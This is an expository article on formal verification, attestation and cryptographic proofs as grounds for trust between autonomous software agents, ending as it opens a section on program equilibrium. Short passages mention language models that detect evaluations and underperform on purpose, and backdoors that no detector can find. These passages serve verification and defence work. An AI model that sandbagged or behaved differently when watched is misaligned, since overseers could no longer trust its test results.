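# Formal verification as a basis for trust between autonomous software agents

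## What a formal proof establishes, and how it differs from trust

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval of each step. Today it is usually a language model that calls tools, which are other programs that search, book or pay on its behalf. An agent (the delegator) that hands a task to a tool or another agent (the delegate) has to decide whether to rely on the delegate. Formal verification is one possible basis for that decision. It establishes, by a machine-checked mathematical proof or an exhaustive check of a model, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do, in every case the statement covers.

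A delegator that needs a tool to make payments from a $100 budget might have three to choose from. The first has a good track record, say ten thousand payments without an overspend. The second has a supplier who promises, in a description or a contract, that spending will stay within the budget. The third comes with a proof that total spending can never exceed the budget, whatever payments the delegator requests.

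*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which treats reputation as the public history of an agent's reliability, points out that an agent can inflate its track record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. As for promises, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that instructions and agreements are text, and text cannot make an agent comply. The law also does not generally treat an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. Hu and Rong's taxonomy of trust between agents, which *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites, also includes stake and constraint. Of track records, promises and proofs, proofs are the least familiar and need some explanation.

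### A budget as a theorem

Suppose the payment tool keeps a running total called *spent*, which starts at zero. When a request arrives, the tool adds the amount to *spent* and compares the result with the budget. If the result is within the budget, the tool sends the payment and stores the new total. Otherwise it refuses and changes nothing. Amounts are whole cents and never negative.

The specification is the precise statement that the program has to satisfy. Here it fits on one line:

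`sum of payments sent ≤ budget`

In computer science, an invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) contains a similar property, written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Two agents share a budget of ten units, and the property is `g false + g true ≤ 10`, where the two terms are the agents' spending. If the first agent has spent 2, the second may spend 3 but not 9.

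A tester would try the payment tool on some sequences of requests. If an amount can be any 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible single requests and roughly 10^96 possible sequences of ten, so even a million tests leave almost everything untried. A proof goes about it differently:

1. At the start the tool has sent nothing. The sum of payments is zero, *spent* is zero, and zero is within the budget.
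2. Suppose that after some number of requests *spent* equals the sum of payments sent, and is within the budget. A request for an amount *a* arrives.
3. If *spent* + *a* is within the budget, the tool sends *a* and stores the new total. The stored total again equals the sum of payments, and the comparison has just shown that it is within the budget.
4. If *spent* + *a* is over the budget, the tool sends nothing, and what was true before the request is still true.

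Every possible history is a start followed by some number of requests, so the invariant holds after every history. Because *a* stands for any amount, four steps can cover cases that no tester will ever reach.

The proof needs the clause in step 2 that *spent* equals the sum of payments, and a tool that violates it can overspend. Suppose a programmer stores totals as 32-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. The budget is 10,000 cents and the tool has already spent 6,000. A request for 4,294,966,296 cents produces a stored total of 5,000, so the tool approves it and sends almost $43 million, even though *spent* never exceeds the budget. A tester who tries plausible amounts will miss this error. Anyone who tries to write the proof for the 32-bit version will fail at step 3, because the stored total no longer equals the sum of payments.

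A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the hardware, and the assumptions used in the proof. One easily overlooked assumption in the four steps is that the tool finishes each request before starting the next. If two agents each request $30 at the same moment, the tool may check both requests against a total of $60 and approve them, bringing the total to $120 against a budget of $100.

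*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of language-model agents overrunning their budgets and reproduces this failure. When an agent split a budget among sub-agents running at once, a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did. Khan's remedy relies on the Rust compiler, which rejects any program that copies a budget or spends from it after handing it on. That guarantee applies to the source code. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always respects the cap, so the compiler stays in the trusted base.

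Even with a sound trusted base, a specification gap remains between what someone proved and what the people relying on the proof wanted. The delegator wanted to lose no more than $100 and to get something for it. The budget property covers only the first of these, and only for payments that go through this tool. A tool that sends the whole $100 to a thief satisfies the property, and so does a tool that refuses every request. Khan's budget has a subtler gap because it caps the spending that the model's provider reports, which equals the bill only if the provider reports truthfully. Khan excludes reasoning models from the main guarantee because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not bound. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on agents that exchange code, warns that a proof of the wrong property can leave people worse off than no proof, because it gives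 them a false sense of security.

### Why an untrusted author can supply the proof

No general procedure can decide, for every program and every interesting property, whether the program has that property. Finding a proof therefore requires a search, which may depend on an idea. In the payment tool, the idea was a small one, to add the clause stating that *spent* equals the sum. A formal proof is a file that records a sequence of steps, each applying a rule from a fixed list. Checking it requires no ideas, because the checker only confirms that each step applies its rule correctly. The checker therefore needs no information about who wrote the proof, how they found it or what they hoped to gain.

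In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, began work on a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, reports that the proof took 11 days and came to 13 million lines of Lean. A reader who doubts the model does not have to read those lines. Anthropic describes a recheck of all 29,511 theorems that the final result uses, but the reader still has to judge whether Lean is sound and whether the final statement, with its definitions, correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem.

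Necula and Lee (1996) put the same asymmetry to practical use in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system's kernel, which has full control of the machine, can save time by letting applications install packet filters, short routines that check whether each incoming network packet should go to the application. But a faulty or hostile filter inside the kernel could overwrite anything. In their scheme, which they called proof-carrying code, the filter's producer attaches a safety proof, and the kernel checks the proof before running the filter.

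The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters let a filter read only from the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, so that it must finish. The producer then uses a fixed procedure to turn the filter's instructions into one logical formula. If the formula is true, no instruction can break the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.

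The kernel computes the formula from the code it receives, rather than relying on the producer's formula, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If an attacker alters the code, the formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer fit. Any altered code that passes the check still satisfies the policy. The formula also uses the processor's own arithmetic, in which addition wraps around at 2^64, so the mistake in the 32-bit payment tool could not be concealed by treating addition as unbounded.

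Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175-megahertz workstation. The file sizes below include both code and proof.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
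| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. When the theorem prover needed no human help, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as it took to check one. The checker was about five pages of C. Because the kernel had already verified that the filters were safe, they needed no checks while running and were about ten times as fast as the interpreted filters then in standard use. For the fourth filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on checking after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the recorded network.

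The four programs were very small, and none contained a loop. A loop needs an invariant, as in the payment tool, and someone has to supply it because the prover could not find one unaided. Necula and Lee wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose file was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They also warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) thought this way of producing proofs was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that generate a proof along with the code. The Fermat result suggests that finding proofs is a much smaller obstacle now, but it does not affect the specification gap.

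Signing software is more common than using proof-carrying code. A digital signature shows where a program came from, but a supplier can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Necula adds that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, the program's origin does not matter, at least for the property that the proof covers.

### Assurance and trust

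Social psychology has two terms, trust and assurance, for the difference between relying on a supplier's good name and relying on a proof. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines trust as a bias in how someone evaluates incomplete information about a partner, and assurance as the perception that the partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. For example, a buyer who believes an unknown seller is honest is trusting, while one who sees that the seller would lose a valuable customer by cheating has assurance, whatever he thinks of the seller's character.

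For software, it helps to widen "assurance" to mean reliance on any mechanism that leaves the other party no room to act otherwise, while trust is reliance on the other party's discretion. A proof provides stricter assurance than incentives do. A seller with every reason to be honest can still cheat, but no sequence of requests will make the proven payment tool overspend if its trusted base holds. A track record mostly supports trust, as does a promise that nothing enforces.

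In the 1994 account, people get assurance by staying in committed relations with partners they know, but this commitment becomes a disadvantage as better opportunities appear elsewhere. Trust helps them leave those relations. A survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of the predictions the two researchers drew from this account. The Americans were more trusting of people in general, and the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations.

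A proof seems to avoid that problem. It comes with the component (any tool, library, service or agent that another agent can choose to use), and anyone can check it, so a delegator can have assurance about a stranger's tool on first use. But somebody must write the specification, and the proof gives assurance only about what the specification covers. The delegator still relies on discretion for everything else, such as the choice of merchant. It also relies on the people who built the checker and the compiler, though one checker can serve for every supplier, so it does not need to be examined again for each new tool.

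### Code, proposed actions and past events

A delegator needs to check a proof about a component's code only once. The proof holds for every later request, as long as the code that runs is the code the delegator checked. If the code is unavailable or too complicated to verify, as with a language model, the delegator can instead demand a proof for each proposed action. In the system of Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, a travel agency's agent must give a new proof before each booking, showing that total commitments, including fees, will stay within 2,000 euros.

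Statements about what has already happened are harder. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives in time, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost. The business needs to find out which payments happened and whether any more can happen.

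Their answer is a Lean theorem about a payment service that records each payment in a journal before authorising it and can close the journal to new entries. The invariant is that the journal contains every payment that has happened or still could. Once the service closes the journal and each authorisation has ended in a payment or an irrevocable cancellation, no further payment can occur under the old authority. This half of the result does not depend on reports about outcomes. When the researchers removed eight of the premises one at a time, such as the rule that the service records a payment before authorising it, Lean rejected every altered proof.

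The theorem guarantees the other half, an exact account of past payments, only if the provider reports each outcome truthfully and every payment goes through the service. Nandi and colleagues show that inspecting reports cannot replace the second assumption. They constructed two histories with identical visible reports, one of which also contained a payment that bypassed the service. Any rule that uses only the reports must give both histories the same verdict. Signing the reports would not help, since a signature identifies a report's author but cannot show what the author left out. A business that wants a complete account therefore has to make sure that no second credential, operator or recovery procedure can reach the payment provider by another route.

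## Which proven properties matter to an agent that delegates

A proof helps a delegator only if it rules out a loss the delegator could otherwise suffer. For example, a travel assistant might use tools written by other people to read a customer's itinerary, find a flight, pay for it and enter it in a shared calendar. The assistant could lose control of its machine, act on a wrong answer, overspend, leak a secret or wait forever. Ruling out each of these losses requires a separate theorem, and a tool with a proof of one may have no proof of the others.

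### Losses that proofs exclude

Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory that belongs to it. If the itinerary reader fails to check a length field, a malicious PDF could make it write past the end of its buffer, which might let the attacker run code on the assistant's machine. A proof of memory safety rules this out for every possible PDF. Because the property does not depend on what a tool is for, one specification can serve thousands of tools. For the same reason, the proof rules out rather little, and a memory-safe reader can still get the departure time wrong.

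Functional correctness means that a program gives the right answer for every input. For a tool that picks the cheapest flight from a list, the specification must require that the chosen flight is on the list and that no flight on the list costs less. Without the first requirement, the tool could return a nonexistent flight with a lower price. Functional correctness rules out the most wrong behavior, but it is the hardest property to state because somebody has to define the right answer, which nobody can do for a task like "find a hotel the customer will like".

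A bound on authority or spending, such as the one on the $100 payment tool, limits what a delegate can do, whatever its reasons. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends bounds on particular operations, such as read-only access to certain rows of a database. It also describes the risk of a "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. A bound limits the damage from such a trick, though it does not prevent it. This makes bounds especially useful when the delegate is a language model, whose mistakes are hard to predict.

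Limits on information flow restrict where data may go. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user books an appointment about a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleague Bob to explain why. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as designed. The paper proposes a rule that event details must be kept from people who are not attending, that anything derived from private data is also private, and that no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient unless the user agrees.

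Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent's tools in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rule but found none once the rule was added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. But the result depends on labels that mark data as private. A company can probably believe the labels on its own tools, but an agent that picks tools on an open market needs a further reason to believe a stranger's labels.

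A stricter property, non-interference, requires that changing a secret input never changes anything an outsider can observe. A violation can't be detected from a single log, because finding one requires comparing two runs. Labels avoid this problem because a program can check them at each call, but these checks also block some harmless messages.

Termination means that every run ends, and progress means that every accepted request eventually gets a reply. Suppose the airline's server is down and the payment tool keeps retrying. The tool never exceeds the budget, but it never returns either, and the seat reservation expires. Necula and Lee's packet filters were certain to terminate because they had no loops. Most useful programs have loops, and proving that a loop ends requires a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of retries left.

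### Why a safe delegate can be useless

Computer scientists divide such properties into safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A safety property fails at a definite moment, such as when the tool sends a payment that breaks the budget, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property has no such moment. A delegator that was promised an eventual reply cannot say after an hour that the promise is broken, because the reply might still arrive.

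Memory safety, spending limits and the privacy rule from Doshi and colleagues are all safety properties. Functional correctness combines a safety property, that any answer the program returns is right, with a liveness property, that the program does return one. Suppliers often prove only the safety property, which a program that runs forever without returning an answer also satisfies.

A component that does nothing, such as a payment tool that refuses every request, satisfies all these safety properties. A supplier who wants a certificate with little effort therefore has an incentive to make the tool reject any request that is hard to reason about. The delegator can protect itself by asking for a clause that states what the tool must accept, for example that it must send every payment that fits the remaining budget and that the account can cover.

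Such a clause is harder to guarantee when the delegate runs on someone else's machine, since the machine's owner can switch it off. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for authenticating the outputs of hosted agents and explicitly does not guarantee liveness. The host may suppress or delay any result, and the system's guarantees apply only to results that arrive. A deadline helps somewhat. A promise to reply within ten seconds is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but proving it requires assuming that the hardware and the network are fast enough.

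Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent also has an obligation to email every attendee after each change to an event. A program that intercepts the agent's tool calls can block all other calls until the emails have gone out, but it cannot make the model write them. If the model moves a meeting and then stops, the attendees won't be notified.

For most tasks, it makes sense to prioritize safety proofs over liveness proofs. A delegator usually cannot recover stolen money or a leaked secret, but it can deal with an unresponsive tool by setting a timeout, keeping a second supplier in reserve and paying only on delivery. Liveness comes first when inaction would cause the loss, as with a tool that must sell shares once their price falls below a limit.

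### Knowing which program is running

Necula and Lee's kernel checked the same code it was about to run, but a delegator that calls a remote service sees only a reply. The supplier could publish a proven payment tool and run a different one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even a valid proof that some code is safe does not assure the delegator that the remote agent is running that code. This binding problem has already caused losses of confidence in practice. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Code signing does not help, because it does not show which program produced a particular output.

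A proof usually concerns source code, but a remote server runs a compiled file. To apply the proof to the service, a delegator needs to link the source to a compiled file, and that file to what the server is running. A reproducible build provides the first link. The developers fix the compiler version, the settings and anything else that could vary, such as timestamps, so that everyone who compiles the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The delegator can then compile the proven source and compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ for any other file. The reproducible build does not show that the compiler translated the source correctly or that any server is running the result.

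Remote attestation supplies the other link. It is hardware-signed evidence of which program is running on a distant machine. The internet's standards body distinguishes three roles, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier assesses it and a relying party acts on the assessment. A delegator may fill the last two roles itself. The procedure in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

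1. The supplier loads the program into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates it from the machine's owner. The hardware computes the program's hash.
2. The program handles the delegator's request, then computes a second hash that covers the request and the reply together.
3. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, with a key that the supplier cannot use for anything else.
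4. The delegator checks the signature, compares the program's hash with the one from its own build, and recomputes the hash of the request and reply.

If everything matches, the delegator knows which program ran and that the reply is that program's output for this request. The delegator should put a fresh random number in each request so that the supplier can't replay an old document. The trusted base now includes the chip, its maker and the maker's handling of keys.

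A hash taken when a program loads does not show what happens to the program afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) recounts how researchers moved from attesting loaded code towards attesting properties of a running system, and presents a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the constraints of its authorised job. A proof of memory safety also helps, because it prevents attackers from exploiting memory errors to take over a program whose hash was correct when it loaded.

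Many suppliers want to keep their code secret, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a way for a delegator to use attestation without seeing it. An auditor inspects the private code and ties the findings to the code's hash, which the supplier can publish without revealing the code. The delegator then has to rely on the auditor's finding that the code has the property, and on the hardware to show that the running code matches the hash.

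Many agents call a commercial language model over the internet, and the model's provider may offer no attestation. For these cases, Grigor and colleagues use notarised transcripts of the encrypted connection to show that a reply came from the provider's server. Producing a transcript typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. But Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider behaves as specified, so the transcript doesn't show which model the provider ran.

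A zero-knowledge proof of inference addresses that last question without special hardware. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider can supply a proof that the model with those weights produced that answer from the given prompt. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that this guarantee covers only the committed weights. It does not show that the weights belong to a particular well-known model, or that the provider did as much computation as the model's declared size suggests. A provider could therefore charge for a large model whose weights are chosen so that it does only the computation of a small one.

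Producing these proofs is also slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving for each token (a word or part of a word) on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same proof system at 388 seconds per forward pass on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 2.36 seconds to verify. The paper's own protocol commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and verifies in 12, but it opens only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs are also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with constant proof size and verification time. That makes checking easier for the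 delegator, but the provider still has to produce the proof.

Even a complete and easily computed proof of which model ran would not establish how that model behaves. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that trusted hardware runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that the intent behind the code was legitimate. If a model writes insecure code, an attested copy of it will too.

### What researchers can prove about a neural network

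A language model is a program, so it is possible in principle to prove theorems about its behaviour. But a property must be stated formally before it can be proved, and nobody has a formal definition of good advice. Researchers instead prove that for every input in a given region, the output satisfies a given set of inequalities. For example, they might prove that changing the brightness of any pixels in an image by up to 1/255 does not change the label a classifier assigns to it.

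An annual competition tests tools for proving such statements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmarks that range from a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters and five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The transformer benchmark used two networks with only about 70,000 parameters each, because its designers had cut them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. Both networks classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

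These tools also have a larger trusted base than a proof checker. The organisers can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the offending input. When a tool reports that the property holds, they generally have no independently known answer to compare it with, so they discover an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run with rounding. The same sort of mismatch broke the 32-bit payment tool. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months with an AI coding agent, which is impressive but does not make the verifier's verdicts easier to check.

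Existing proofs about language models mostly concern single parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, near five sample inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They studied the simplified networks that auditors use to read a model's internal features, and asked which features must stay active when someone swaps words for synonyms. On one GPT-2 layer, only two or three of the twenty strongest features provably stayed active, so a proof of this kind mainly shows an auditor how little the readings guarantee. Part of the reason so few did is that GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

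Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, make more progress with whole models by addressing a more modest question: how likely is the reply to one particular prompt to pass an automated test? The verifier starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on this probability. It then repeatedly takes the most likely unfinished reply and computes the probabilities of all its continuations. If it finds a complete reply with probability 0.3 that passes, the lower bound rises to 0.3. If it finds one with probability 0.2 that fails, the upper bound falls to 0.8. The user can stop at any time and the bounds will be correct.

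The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task, many with adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as safe if the reply would pass with probability at least 0.9. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 completing computer code, the verifier proved 25 prompts safe and 155 risky, and left 120 undecided, taking about two minutes per prompt. Each proof is a real guarantee about a large model, but it covers only one prompt, one sampling setting and replies of at most 32 tokens, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. A delegator rarely knows its prompts in advance, and an agent's reply may run to thousands of tokens.

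*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input to cover all prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Looking inside the network can avoid some of this work, but the worst case remains bad. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects its input, and proves that deciding whether it accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer with exponentially growing memory can solve. The length of the shortest accepted input can be doubly exponential in the size of the network. If acceptance stands for misbehaviour, the network might misbehave only on an input too long for any tester or attacker to write down, so the result counts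 more against a general verification procedure than against any deployed model.

Backdoors are a more practical concern. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that someone planted in training. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved that for a common kind of network, checking non-interference is co-NP-complete, about as hard as checking that a logical formula is always true. Detecting a trigger drawn from a finite alphabet is harder still, because it means searching for a trigger and checking that it works on all inputs. Wurm also cites Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

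These are all worst-case results. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which uses such results to argue against general guarantees, accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. For now, a delegator can get strong proofs about the ordinary programs around a model but only narrow ones about the model itself. Doshi and colleagues therefore want something independent of the agent to enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call before it runs.

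### When a proof is worth its price

A verified component still carries some residual risk, from the specification gap, the trusted base and the binding. An unverified one carries more risk and usually needs watching. A delegator that wants the lowest expected cost should choose the verified component when

`price + residual risk × loss < other price + other risk × loss + monitoring cost`

where the left side belongs to the verified component. Some purely illustrative numbers show how this works. Let the verified tool cost $3 per job, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure. The unverified tool costs $1, needs $0.50 of monitoring and fails seriously once in 1,000 jobs despite the monitoring.

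| Loss if the job fails | Expected cost, verified | Expected cost, unverified |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3.00 | $1.60 |
| $1,500 | $3.02 | $3.00 |
| $10,000 | $3.10 | $11.50 |

The tools break even at a loss of about $1,515. Below that, a sensible delegator takes the unverified tool, and that choice is not evidence against proofs in general. Coverage matters as much as price. If the theorem excludes only half of the ways a job can go wrong, the remaining risk is about 1 in 2,000 and the break-even loss doubles to roughly $3,000. The formula also treats a loss of $10,000 as a hundred times as bad as one of $100. If the larger loss would bankrupt a delegator, that delegator should pay more for the proof than the table suggests.

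*Intelligent AI Delegation* calls the extra cost of verified execution a reliability premium, and predicts that careful delegation of very simple, low-stakes tasks will cost more than the tasks are worth. It also warns that safety could become a luxury good, and proposes mandatory verification for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data.

The hardest number to obtain is the unverified tool's risk. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, so after *n* clean trials a delegator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean calls, and matching the verified tool's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. When the evidence is a proof, no formula gives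 the verified tool's risk, so somebody has to judge how likely it is that the specification, the checker or the hardware is wrong.

Small failure rates add up over a long job. If each call fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 calls is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A tool that has completed 3,000 calls without a failure may still have nearly a one in ten chance of failing at least once in the next 100.

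The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the next call resembles the earlier ones, and a provider that can recognise high stakes can break this assumption. Suppose a delegator thinks there is a 1% chance that a provider is an opportunist that handles payments below $1,000 perfectly and steals anything larger. After ten thousand clean payments of $20, the chance is still 1%, because an honest provider and an opportunist would have produced identical records. Concern for its reputation deters the opportunist only while its future business is worth more than the theft.

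This can happen even if the provider is honest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on tests. A delegator could disguise its tests as high-stakes jobs, but this works only if the delegate cannot detect the disguise. A theorem about the payment tool holds equally for payments of $20 and $50,000, even if the tool can distinguish between them.

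### Tasks whose results a delegator can check

Sometimes the delegator does not need to know anything about the delegate, because it can check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, as a characteristic of the task. Highly verifiable tasks, such as formal code verification or mathematical proofs, permit what the paper calls "trustless" delegation. An agent that orders a Lean proof from an unknown model can run the checker on the result, so the model's errors can at worst waste time and resources, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes. This also removes the binding problem, because it no longer matters which program produced the answer.

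Checking results works only when the check can come before the harm. A delegator can reject a faulty proof and lose little, but checking a payment after it has left the account is not much use. Irreversible actions need either a proof about the component that performs them or a check on each action before it takes effect.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a rule it calls contract-first decomposition, under which a delegator should hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The checks may come from the delegator itself, an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof or a vote among several agents with money at stake. The rule seems sound for much of programming. It is less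 convincing for tasks whose value depends on how the parts work together. An agent can check the spelling, length and sources of a market analysis separately and still not know whether the conclusion is right.

For open-ended research and other work that is hard to check, the paper proposes relying on reputation. An agent's reputation is an asset it loses by behaving badly, so it has a reason to behave well even when nobody can inspect the particular job. A delegator can also match an agent's authority to its record, capping transactions and requiring oversight for newcomers while giving more freedom to agents with a long history. To stop agents from building up a score on easy jobs, the paper suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials for specific skills. For disputes over subjective work, it adds deposits that an agent forfeits if a panel rules against it, and corrections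 to the record when errors surface later.

A reputation is a record of past verdicts, and those verdicts carry little information if delegators could not judge the results. Reputation therefore works best when a delegator cannot check the work today but the truth comes out eventually, or when an expert can judge a sample of it. For example, a weather forecaster can earn a meaningful reputation for accuracy, unlike an adviser on events a century away.

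### When a missing proof is informative

So far the delegator has judged each tool by the evidence that comes with it, but economists have also studied what buyers should infer from evidence that a seller leaves out. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw, the average falls, and buyers offer even less. Trade can shrink to the worst cars or stop. Agents that choose among tools they cannot inspect face a similar market.

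In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, all but the worst have a reason to do so. Suppose five tools are worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 to a delegator, which cannot tell them apart and offers the average, $6. The suppliers of the $10 and $8 tools gain by proving their tools' value. The three unproven tools are then worth $4 on average, so the supplier of the $6 tool also gains by proving its value. That leaves two tools with an average value of $3, so the supplier of the $4 tool does the same. Only the supplier of the $2 tool has no reason to disclose, and the delegator can infer the tool's quality from that supplier's silence.

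The argument holds only if proofs are cheap. If a proof costs $3.50 per sale, only the best supplier discloses, because it nets $6.50 by disclosing and $6 by staying silent. The other four average $5, and the $8 supplier would net only $4.50 by disclosing, so it stays silent alongside the worst. As proofs get cheaper, an unexplained missing proof becomes stronger evidence of a poor supplier, so the falling cost matters even to delegators that never read a proof.

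Several other conditions must hold before a buyer can treat a missing proof as evidence of a poor tool. Suppliers must know the quality of their own tools and be unable to fake the evidence. A proof checker guards against fake proofs of the theorem, and attestation guards against false claims about which program is running. Disclosure must not reveal trade secrets, or a good supplier may withhold a proof to protect them. Buyers must notice that a proof is missing and infer that the tool is probably poor, and experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents do this. Buyers also need a common specification. If each supplier can choose its own theorem, it can offer a valid proof of something trivial for a poor tool, and buyers have to compare the theorems before they can learn anything from the presence or absence of a proof.

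Finally, a good supplier must be able to produce the proof. A payment tool without a budget theorem may soon deserve suspicion because its supplier could have obtained one, but no supplier can yet prove that a language model behaves well, so the lack of such a proof is no reason for extra suspicion.

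## Cooperation between programs that can prove facts about each other

So far only the delegator has had something to lose, but two agents often have to rely on each other. Imagine that two companies' agents agree to swap datasets once, each sending its own at the same moment. A real dataset is worth 2 points to the agent that receives it and costs the sender 1 point to prepare. Either agent can save that point by sending junk. If each starts with 1 point, they end up with these scores, the first agent's before the second's:

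| | Second agent cooperates (real data) | Second agent defects (junk) |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the same scores. Defecting scores 3 instead of 2 if the other agent sends real data, and 1 instead of 0 if it sends junk. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it scores higher whatever the other agent does. Both agents defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by both sending real data. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

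The usual remedy for cheating is repetition, since an agent that expects to trade again has a reason to cooperate. But *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that some games happen only once. It also cites experiments in which a gradual change in conditions made cooperation in a network collapse suddenly. Software agents can instead show each other their code.

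### Programs that read each other

Suppose each company submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither company could do better by changing only its own program.

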